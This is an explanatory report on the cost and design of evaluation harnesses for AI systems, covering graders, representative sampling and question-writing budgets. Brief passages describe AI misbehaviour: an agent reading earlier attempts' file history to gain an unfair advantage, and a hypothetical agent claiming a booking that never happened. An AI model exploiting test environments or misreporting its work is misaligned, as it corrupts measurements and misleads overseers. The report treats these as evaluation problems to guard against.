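# Evaluation harnesses for AI systems: what representative test sets and repeated testing cost, and whether teams can afford them

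## What is an evaluation harness, and what does a team pay for when it builds one?

An evaluation harness is software that gives an AI system test questions, records what it does, grades the results and adds up the scores. The questions together are called the test set. Each question is either a request for information ("Does my policy cover a burst pipe?") or a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and comes with a way to grade the result. Companies that build products on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use harnesses to measure how often a product does its job and whether a new version does it better.

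This kind of testing costs more than testing ordinary software because people have to write the questions and each attempt at a question incurs a fee for using the model. Whether a team can afford it depends largely on how many questions it needs and how often it has to ask them, and both numbers result from some peculiarities of language models.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

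To test an ordinary program, a programmer writes down an input and the expected output, runs the program once and checks that the output matches. A test that passes will keep passing unless someone changes the code. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives four reasons why this method fails for software built on a language model: the output varies between attempts, differently worded answers can be equally right, nobody has written down exactly what a good answer is, and the provider may change the model.

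A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. It writes one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) and normally picks each token at random from the probable candidates. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same text every time.

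In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The paper traces the differences to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, the totals differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks.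 Code that fixed the order of addition produced 1,000 identical answers but ran more slowly (42 seconds against 26 in one test), and a team that rents its model from a provider cannot install it.

Results vary more from run to run with an agent, an AI model that works in many steps and uses tools such as a browser, a database or a command line, because a small difference early on can change everything after it. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that do web development, included two set-ups that ran at temperature zero and differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have come out the same, but 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%, passed in one run and failed in the other. Averaging over many questions hides some of this variation but does not remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000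 attempts at programming tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

*We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, an early letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, distinguishes tasks with one right answer from tasks with many. If a system routes customer emails to the right department, a team can grade it against a list of emails with the correct departments. If it summarises the emails, there are too many good summaries to list. Agents can also find solutions that whoever wrote the question never thought of. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes a flight-booking question on which the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, even though its solution would have left the customer better off.

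### The parts of a harness

One of the best documented harnesses belongs to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents that a Princeton University team runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They used it to run 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000, testing nine models on nine benchmarks, which are test sets that many teams share to compare systems. The benchmarks cover programming, web navigation, scientific research and airline customer service.

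In HAL, a benchmark supplies the questions, any files they need, limits such as a maximum time, and the scoring procedure. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week even though the questions were already written, because many benchmarks came without a standard harness and each had its own data formats and measures of success. HAL's common interface cut the work to hours.

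An evaluation harness needs a way to run the system it tests. A scaffold is the program around a model that supplies tools, instructions and memory, making the model an agent. HAL requires only that a scaffold have one function, named "run", that takes in the questions and returns the responses. Any agent with that function can be tested on any of the benchmarks. A separate library translates between the interfaces of the different model providers. The score always measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic stresses.

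**Isolated environments.** Each attempt should start from a clean workspace so that earlier attempts can't affect it. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history left by earlier attempts. HAL can run attempts without isolation for quick development work, in containers (sealed-off workspaces on a shared machine), or in virtual machines (complete simulated computers) in a data centre. It can start hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours, and it deletes them afterwards so they stop costing money.

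The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports results from one benchmark of command-line tasks, run under six resource settings with the same model, harness and questions. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the pass rate, the share of attempts graded as successful, rose by six percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that needed the extra memory, so the limit became part of what the test measured.

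A **grader** decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a program, a person or a model judge (a language model that grades another system's output). When the system being tested is an agent, the grader should usually check the result rather than the agent's account of it. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

Graders can also be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists the model at 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual scoring, so grading alone can account for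 a large part of such a gap.

**Logs.** HAL records every model call and tool use, and labels each record with the question it belongs to. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running the airline benchmark with a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository before they learned from the logs that the scaffold's worked examples included questions from the test set. They had to throw out the results, and they could not have found the leak from the final scores alone. Logs also help a team find failures unrelated to ability. For instance, a provider may refuse a request because too many have arrived at once, and the agent may return nothing instead of trying again. A harness without good records counts that as a wrong answer.

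Providers bill by the token. In September 2025, prices for the models on HAL ranged from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens. The harness calculates the cost of each question by counting the tokens and multiplying by the listed prices, which someone has to keep current. It then reports accuracy and cost. HAL plots accuracy against cost so that readers can see which agents are most accurate for a given budget.

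Few product teams need to build all of this. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their own system for managing virtual machines from scratch and call it a significant engineering project, but ready-made frameworks now exist, and some are free. Anthropic advises picking a framework quickly and putting the effort into the questions and graders. That seems right, because a framework can supply nearly every part of a harness except questions that fit the product.

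### Testing a model and testing a product

HAL's benchmarks compare models and agents in general. A company with a finished product usually wants to know whether that product, with its own instructions, documents and tools, handles what its own users ask. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) calls tests of models "frontier evals" and tests of one product or workflow "contextual evals", and argues that businesses need to create contextual evals for themselves. OpenAI sells models and has an interest in customers getting good results from them, but independent evidence supports the point.

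Commey tested two small open models on 30 questions for each type of task, changing only the instructions. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models. When the task was to answer from supplied documents with citations, some generic rules of the kind developers add to improve results overall did harm. In the worst case, one model's correct answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The experiment is too small to establish how instructions affect language models in general, and Commey does not claim that it does. But because the model itself had not changed, its published benchmark scores would have stayed the same, and only a test of the application could reveal the damage.

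Public benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist of models, and they suit companies that make models. But most teams build on a model that someone else has made, so they need a test of their product. This kind of test costs more to set up because the team has to pay for writing the questions, which a public benchmark already includes.

### The cost formula

The spending falls into three parts: writing the questions, running and grading them, and keeping everything in working order. For one year:

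**yearly cost = n·w + E·n·k·(r + g) + M**

Here n is the number of questions, w is the cost of writing one, E is the number of evaluations in the year, and k is the number of attempts at each question per evaluation. Each attempt costs r to run and g to grade, and M is the cost of upkeep. The costs w, r and g are averages, since some questions take far longer to write or answer than others.

E and k both multiply the number of attempts. A team sets k above one because an unchanged system gives varying answers to the same question. E grows when the system, or something it depends on, changes, sometimes without warning. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model on the day that version was released, but kept the old name. The number of questions, n, appears twice in the formula because a larger test set costs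 more to write and more to run at every evaluation. Most of the writing cost, n·w, comes in the first year.

Ng's letter, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, gives an example of the middle term. Testing 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 questions, with one attempt per question at a cent per attempt, costs 20 × 1,000 × $0.01 = $200. Ng leaves out the cost of grading and counts only the text that goes into the model. He writes that development on many of his projects had cost almost nothing until the evaluations began.

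Upkeep is the hardest term to estimate. It includes the initial work on the harness, such as the person-week for a new benchmark, and continuing repairs. When OpenAI released two models without support for a setting that many scaffolds relied on, those scaffolds stopped working until someone rewrote them. Questions need repairs too. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in a well-known agent benchmark. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Anthropic eventually gave the core infrastructure to dedicated teams, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the questions.

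### An illustrative example: the claims assistant

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. It looks up the policy and the claim file, explains what the policy covers and tells the customer which documents to send. The insurer is invented and all the figures are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| n | questions in the test set | 400 |
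| w | cost of writing one question | $150 |
| E | evaluations a year | 100 |
| k | attempts per question in each evaluation | 5 |
| r | cost of one attempt | $0.50 |
| g | cost of grading one attempt | $0.10 |
| M | upkeep for the year | left open |

The $150 pays for two hours of a claims specialist's time at $75 an hour. In that time, the specialist can draft a realistic customer message, find the right answer in the policy wording and write down how to grade a reply. A hundred evaluations a year is roughly two a week. There is no figure for upkeep because it depends on how much of the harness the insurer builds itself and how often the assistant's model, tools and policies change.

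## How does a team choose questions that represent real use?

The claims assistant's score on 400 questions is useful to the insurer only if it predicts how well the assistant will serve real customers. The test set therefore has to be representative, meaning that its mix of questions, after any weighting, matches what users ask. Like an opinion pollster, the team defines a population, the full collection of requests it wants to draw conclusions about, and samples from it at random so that personal preference doesn't affect which requests are included. If the team deliberately oversamples one kind of request, it corrects the overall score by weighting each kind's score by its real share of traffic.

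### Defining the population

Usage differs so much between products that a team can't simply borrow someone else's mix of questions. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with a coding agent in JetBrains' programming tools. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark built from reported software issues, but for well under half of the messages in the longer real sessions. In the rest, engineers asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run something. Three public collections of developers' conversations each showed a different mix again. The paper concludes that no benchmark is realistic for everyone, and that whoever builds one should name the use it is meant for and measure that use.

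Few benchmark builders sample this carefully. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One example in the paper is a calculator-free mathematics exam with numbers chosen to be easy to work with, where a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with 1,016 US occupations and finds that agent development leans towards programming, while most employment and economic value are in other kinds of work. A team also can't rely on a benchmark's name to know what it covers. A "poetry" benchmark, for example,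 may not test haiku at all (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, *BenchBrowser*, 2026).

A team can also put a number on the match between a test set and real use. Slinko and colleagues describe usage by three distributions: the length of sessions, the types of request, and the transitions from one type to the next. For each of these they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the benchmark and real use, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity S, and the three similarities combine into a score out of 100:

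**alignment = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transition)^(1/3)**

Because the formula multiplies the similarities, a benchmark that gets one distribution completely wrong scores zero, even if it matches the others well. In a trial on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the researchers split each task into several messages, as real users might send them, which gave a score of 59.6. Adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but did not consistently change how many tasks they solved.

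### From usage logs to test questions

A team whose product is already in use can take its questions from the logs, but it first has to decide what counts as one request. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* that developers change their requirements as they talk to an agent, spread one piece of work over several sessions and have unrelated conversations in between. Their software regroups the logs into episodes with one goal each, and they built a public set of 242 tasks from these episodes. For the claims assistant, a sensible unit is a customer's message together with the conversation before it, because a message like "And what about the garage?" is unclear on its own. OpenAI uses this unit when it tests new models on old ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan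 and colleagues describe picking a user message at random, deleting everything after it and having the new model write the next reply.

The team **removes personal data** before anyone reads the logs. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and software removed account identifiers and other identifying details. They also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Each exclusion narrows the population, and they accept that their estimates best describe the remaining traffic. If the insurer drops all messages with photographs, its score won't measure how well the system handles claims that depend on them.

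If the assistant looks up records, the insurer has to put the same invented name, policy number and dates in both the message and the claim file. If these details are missing or don't match, the look-up fails for a reason that no customer would encounter.

The team then groups the requests by type. Commey's example for a customer-support system has 40% order inquiries, 25% return requests, 20% product questions, 10% complaints and 5% off-topic messages. A language model can sort thousands of messages into such groups, but not perfectly. The three models that Slinko and colleagues compared agreed on 76.1% of labels. Since each group's size later becomes its weight, someone should check a sample of the labels by hand.

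If the team doesn't know the types in advance, it can use software to find them. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a method in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of their course for more than 700 engineers and product managers. They suggest converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clustering messages whose numbers are close. They would sample each cluster in proportion to its size, with extra questions from the small ones.

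Sampling separately from each group is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata. The insurer's traffic is 70% routine questions, 25% account-specific questions and 5% complaints, so a proportional split of 400 questions would be 280, 100 and 20. With only 20 complaints, a single answer moves the pass rate for complaints by five percentage points. The insurer therefore chooses 160, 140 and 100, and will need weights to undo the distortion. (How many questions a group needs for a dependable score is a separate calculation.)

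**Rare but high-stakes cases** need to be added by hand, because random sampling mostly misses them. A type of request that makes up one message in 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a random sample of 400. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses far larger samples and still rules out measuring behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The insurer therefore adds cases such as a customer mentioning a serious injury or an attempt to trick the assistant into approving a claim.

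Commey also recommends including near misses, which resemble a common question but need a different answer. For example, "How do I return a damaged item?" and "How do I return an item I changed my mind about?" may fall under different policies. While working on web search, Anthropic learned to test both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. Its test set included questions Claude should look up and questions it should answer without searching, because a set with only the first kind would reward a model for searching every time. Cases like these belong in a separate score because their share of the traffic is close to zero or unknown.

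Finally, the team sets some questions aside. Developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes its test will gradually fit it to those questions. To detect this, the team holds out questions that nobody reads while changing the system and runs them only occasionally. If the score rises on the familiar questions but not on the held-out ones, the gain probably won't reach users. Near-copies of a question have to go on the same side of the split, or the held-out questions aren't unseen. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends a held-out subset for published benchmarks, to guard against contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. Using questions from private logs reduces that risk, but a team can still fit its system to the held-out questions if it consults them every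 time it chooses between two versions.

A set drawn from logs also ages as users change what they ask. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better. Differences between the test environment and the live product were a bigger problem than outdated questions, and were the main reason their worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. They estimate that with a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

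### Two sets built from real requests

Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, built a test set for WandBot, an assistant that answers questions about the company's documentation. Its GPT-4-era account, *How to Evaluate an LLM, Part 1*, starts with 872 logged questions. Removing exact duplicates left 801, and deleting four unsuitable questions left 797. The author then read the shortest messages and removed those that were no use for testing, along with a block of dummy text, which left 763. A program found near-duplicates by measuring how many words two questions shared, and removing these left 671. Another program sorted the remaining questions into 132 clusters, and GPT-4 picked one hard question from each. The target had been 100 to 150 questions, the most that the company's engineers felt they could grade by hand repeatedly.

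The finished set covers most of the product's features, which suited its purpose, but its average score would not estimate how often WandBot helps its users. Removing duplicates discarded the information about which questions were common, so a cluster of thirty questions counted as much as a cluster of two. The company could have corrected this by keeping the original counts and using them as weights. Weights would not correct for the instruction to pick hard questions, but choosing at random within each cluster would have avoided that problem with no extra work.

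*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built a test set for coding agents. The team started with tens of thousands of code changes that developers had made with an AI assistant, and paired each change with the developer's original request. It kept only conversations with a single request. Automatic filters then removed messages generated from templates, requests that mentioned the finished change (because an agent could look it up), and requests that no program can test, such as those for documentation or an explanation. The team also dropped changes it couldn't cleanly undo in the current code. After further checks on the tests themselves, 132 tasks remained.

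Two authors checked 100 of the filter's decisions about which requests were testable and agreed with 87. In ten of the 13 errors, the filter had rejected a usable request, and in the other three it had accepted an unusable one, so its errors mostly make the test set smaller.

The remaining requests look very different from those in public benchmarks. Developers used internal names without explaining them, referred to earlier changes by number and asked the agent to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code. The tasks were also varied, with no category making up more than a quarter of the total. But the set includes only single requests that a program can test and that led to a change the developer kept. If the assistant failed and the developer gave up, there was no finished change, so the request could not be included. That probably makes the tasks easier than real traffic, although the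 five models that Meta tested still solved only 42.9% to 58.2% of them.

Meta has to rebuild the set periodically because its code and tools change so fast that old tasks stop working. These rebuilds are the main reason to filter tasks automatically. For SWE-bench Verified, an earlier public benchmark, 90 engineers screened the tasks by hand, which would be impractical to repeat for every rebuild.

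### Before there are any logs

A team that has not launched yet has no customer conversations to draw on, so the obvious source of questions is its own experts. They know which mistakes would do serious damage and can supply critical cases that might not turn up in months of logs. They are worse at imitating customers. A claims specialist tends to write a complete message in the industry's vocabulary, when a real customer might write "pipe burst, what now". Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the company stopped using carefully curated test sets for Sidekick, its assistant for shop owners, because it no longer wanted to guess every possible interaction in advance. It now samples real conversations, and at least three product experts label each one.

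Pilot users ask questions in their own words, but volunteers and employees are more patient than the public, know the product better and have fewer genuine complaints. If mistakes would do little harm, a team can get a better sample by releasing the product early to more people. Weights & Biases did this with WandBot, which it released after only informal checks, but it warns against doing so in sensitive fields such as law and health care. That warning largely applies to an insurer too.

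The third source is a language model, which tends to produce generic, repetitive questions when simply asked for test questions. Husain and Shankar recommend first listing the ways requests differ and writing about 20 combinations by hand. The insurer's requests could differ by type of claim, the customer's mood and the stage the claim has reached, so one combination might be "burst pipe, frustrated, documents missing". A model then generates more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each one into a message.

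This produces variety with little effort, but not the right proportions, because the team invented the combinations and doesn't yet know how often each will occur. Husain and Shankar also list situations in which the messages may be misleading: specialised documents, languages and dialects with little training data, high-stakes fields, groups of users whom the training data represents poorly, and any case where nobody can check whether a message is realistic. Policy wordings are specialised documents, so the insurer should have a claims specialist read what the model writes.

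A team building a general chatbot may be able to use public chat logs in place of its own. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts of model misbehaviour with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, which WildChat's short conversations hardly cover. WildChat would be of little help to the claims assistant, which mostly looks things up in policies and claim files.

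Practitioners disagree about how much testing to prepare at this stage. Anthropic recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the system has them, partly because it forces a team to define success. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this. They argue that a language model can fail in so many ways that a team will guess wrong and waste effort, so the team should write graders for errors it has found. The right choice seems to depend on how serious a mistake would be. A company can't responsibly let customers discover the first errors in an insurance assistant, so it needs invented questions before launch and should replace them with questions sampled from its logs as those arrive.

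### Turning failures into questions

Husain and Shankar's method is error analysis, which they call the most important activity in evaluation. A reviewer who knows the field reads traces, the complete records of what the user wrote, what the system replied and which tools it used. For each trace, the reviewer writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong, since an early mistake often causes the later ones, then sorts the notes into categories and counts them. The reviewer continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure, with 100 traces as a rough minimum.

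Suppose the insurer reads 100 conversations and finds nine in which the assistant quoted an expired version of the policy and four in which it asked for a document the customer had already sent. It can fix simple bugs straight away and turn each remaining failure into a test question, with the customer's message, the relevant files and a way to recognise a correct reply. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and suggests looking for such failures in the bug tracker and the support queue.

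A set that grows in this way gets better at catching old mistakes, but its average score no longer shows how well the product handles real traffic. If the insurer adds only messages that the assistant got wrong, the current version starts near 0% on them, even if it handles 80% of all traffic correctly. After the repairs, the score may approach 100%, but it still won't measure the assistant's accuracy across all traffic.

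Chance adds a second distortion. Because a model's answers vary, a team can add a question to the set after the assistant fails it once, even if the assistant normally gets it right four times out of five. The assistant will probably pass it on the next run, and the score will rise although nobody has improved the assistant.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the problem is serious in practice. Williams and colleagues compared their random sample with a set of prompts that had previously caused ChatGPT models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new release. The random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would go up or down in 12 of them, while the prompts chosen for past failures did so in seven, hardly better than chance. Thirteen cases are few, and they concern misbehaviour rather than the quality of ordinary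 answers. For GPT-5.4, the random sample's predictions also beat the simple guess that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories.

User feedback is selective in the same way. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 261 of WandBot's 872 questions, and 74 of those ratings (28%) were negative. The ratings are a good place to look for failures, but they don't show how the assistant did on the other 611 questions.

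Commey's remedy is to record where each question came from. The team can then estimate real quality from the random sample alone and use the failures as a regression set, a collection of questions that an earlier version could handle. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on such a set, so any drop suggests that a change has broken something.

### Two scores for the claims assistant

The insurer draws its 400 questions at random within each of its three groups and makes one full run. All figures are illustrative.

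| Type of request | Share of traffic | Questions | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 160 | 136 | 85% |
| Account-specific | 25% | 140 | 98 | 70% |
| Complaint | 5% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The raw score is the number of passes divided by the number of questions: 294 / 400 = 73.5%. The weighted score multiplies each group's pass rate by its share of the traffic:

**0.70 × 85% + 0.25 × 70% + 0.05 × 60% = 80%**

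The weighted score estimates what share of customers' requests the assistant handles correctly, so 80% is the figure to give a manager who asks how good the assistant is. The raw score is lower because the test overrepresents complaints, the hardest group, which make up a quarter of the test but only a twentieth of the insurer's traffic.

Comparing versions by raw score can lead a team to choose the wrong one. Teams often do this because both versions face the same questions. Suppose a new version raises the pass rate on complaints from 60% to 75% but lowers it on routine questions from 85% to 80%. The raw score rises to 75.25%, but the weighted score falls to 77.25%, and most customers would be worse off with the new version.

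The insurer can also change the weights without running a new test. If a storm pushes complaints up to 15% of traffic and routine questions down to 60%, the same pass rates give a weighted score of 77.5%. This assumes that complaints after a storm are about as hard as ordinary ones, which the insurer should check with a fresh sample. To decide whether the assistant should answer complaints at all, the insurer needs the 60% pass rate on complaints and the likely cost of each wrong answer to an angry customer, rather than either weighted score.

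## What does it cost to write, check and replace the questions?

The insurer's 400 questions cost $60,000 to write, at $150 each. The $150 is illustrative, but it is within the range for real test sets, where a question can cost from under a dollar to several hundred dollars. The insurer also has to pay for checking and replacing questions, because some drafts are faulty and good questions go out of date.

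### Paying people to write questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a public set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The prizes add up to $500,000, or $200 per public question. The real cost was higher, because this figure leaves out the reviewers' time and the work of most contributors, who were credited as authors of the paper but not paid. An insurer that needs questions about burst pipes can't offer academic credit and would have to pay for every question.

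The project sent a question to human review only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this filter. That works out to about 28 attempts for each of the 2,500 public questions. A product team doesn't need to filter for difficulty, so it can expect to keep a larger share of the questions it writes.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, comes with a professional's finished version. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe recruiting professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and rejecting more than nine in ten applicants. They don't publish what they paid, but they estimate each task's value from the hours it takes and the median wage for the occupation. The average task takes 8.6 hours and is worth $391. A few very long tasks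 raise the average, and the median task is worth $147. The estimate leaves out writing the request and the five reviews that an average task went through. The researchers also think that people this experienced cost more than the median wage. But the experts based the tasks on work from their own jobs, so they may not have had to redo all of it.

In tests of agents, people can spend most of their time labelling what the agents do rather than writing tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Language models drafted the 305 tasks, and 25 people then spent over 5,000 hours labelling the agents' attempts step by step, or about 16 hours per task. At the claims specialist's rate of $75 an hour, each task would cost about $1,200, but the chip company Nvidia, which ran the project, probably paid far less, since 80% of the workers were in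 India and Nigeria.

Another expense is paying people to attempt the tasks, which shows whether each task is feasible and provides a human score to compare with the AI's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this for RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), METR collected 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. The attempts took up to 568 hours in total, or about 81 per task. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $6,000 per task, not including computing. The insurer can avoid most of this expense because its files already contain the replies its staff sent to customers.

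Questions that take only minutes each are much cheaper. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice in Chinese, 16 students wrote 800 sample requests for a preliminary study, at $7 an hour and about six minutes each. Two law graduates then spent 15 hours each, at $15 an hour, judging whether each request contained enough information. Writing cost 70 cents per request and checking 56 cents, but nobody had to supply a correct answer. *MRMR* (2025), which tests searches across text and images, paid $7 an hour for ten minutes of annotation and four of validation per question, or $1.63 each. Its annotators started from existing questions with answers and AI-written explanations.

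Skilled work can be low-paid. Doctors who wrote answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical test in Bangla, earned 400 to 600 taka (roughly $3 to $5) an hour, compared with 346 taka for a newly recruited government doctor in Bangladesh.

A language model can write questions for even less. *FinInteract* (2026) reports paying 31 cents in model fees for each of its deliberately ambiguous questions about company filings, even though only about one passage in nine produced a usable question. That figure excludes the cost of having people check 10 to 20% of the results. If a $75-an-hour specialist spent ten minutes on one question in five, checking would add an average of $2.50 per question, about eight times the cost of generating it.

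| Test set | Questions | Human work | Pay | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 8.6 hours to do an average task, plus five reviews | Not published | $391 for doing the task, at median wages |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Nearly 1,000 contributors, hours unknown | $500,000 in prizes | $200 in prizes |
| OSWorld-Pro | 305 | Over 5,000 hours by 25 people | Not published | About 16 hours of labelling |
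| RE-Bench | 7 | 71 expert attempts | Unknown | Up to 81 hours of human attempts |
| MRMR | About 50 per annotator | 14 minutes per question | $7 an hour | $1.63 |
| LexPilot, preliminary study | 800 | 110 hours by 18 people | $7 and $15 an hour | $1.26, without answers |
| FinInteract | 173 | Spot checks | Not published | $0.31 in model fees, before checks |

The insurer's $150 is closer to the top of the table than the bottom, which seems right for questions that require someone to read a policy and work out the answer.

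### Checking the drafts

A draft question may be ambiguous, like "Am I covered for water damage?" when the answer depends on where the water came from. The reference answer may be wrong, perhaps because the specialist looked at last year's policy. Or the grader may be too strict and reject a reply that says "a list of damaged items" because it lacks the words "contents schedule".

These faults distort the score. Suppose the assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, but 20 of the 400 have faults that make the grader fail every reply. If those 20 are otherwise typical, the measured score is 0.80 × 380 / 400 = 76%. A wrong reference answer can even make an improvement lower the score, when a better version stops giving the same wrong answer.

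Thorough checking takes time that organisers often don't have. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to confirm a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After publication, Phan and colleagues paid the public for reports of errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. They also audited two samples of 200 questions, removing or revising suspect ones in between, and estimate that experts still dispute 15.4% of the public set, which would be about 385 questions.

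Difficult material needs more than one checker. In a separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper that settled the answer. A team that relies on one checker will throw out some sound questions and have to pay to replace them.

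The method of checking also matters. The reviewers for OSWorld-Pro were supposed to comment on each annotator's labels, but each task involved 5 to 20 hours of work, and they found it hard to give complete feedback. Wang and colleagues therefore had reviewers label the task themselves before comparing their labels with the annotator's. The two sets of labels agreed closely, but this meant doing much of the work twice. The insurer could do something similar by having a second specialist answer the customer's message without seeing the reference answer. Any difference between the two answers would suggest a mistake or an ambiguous question.

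### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, avoided the cost of writing questions by taking them from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects. An agent receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the problem. The harness then runs tests that the agent can't see, including those the developers wrote for their own repair. Most of the benchmark's later problems arose because the developers' tests weren't written to judge other people's solutions.

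OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could work on their own, but suspected that some tasks were impossible. One task was based on a report that a program ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, an agent had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion it never saw.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Candidates first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for the vagueness of its description and the unfairness of its tests, and a 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the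 final set had 500.

The developers assessed each of 1,699 tasks three times, making 5,097 assessments, or about ten for every task that OpenAI kept. OpenAI doesn't give the developers' hours or pay. If each assessment took half an hour at $75 an hour, screening would have cost about $380 per task kept, more than twice what the insurer pays to write a question from scratch.

Screening roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the best open-source scaffold, from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase could have come from dropping difficult tasks along with impossible ones, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so scores on the original set had understated the agents' abilities.

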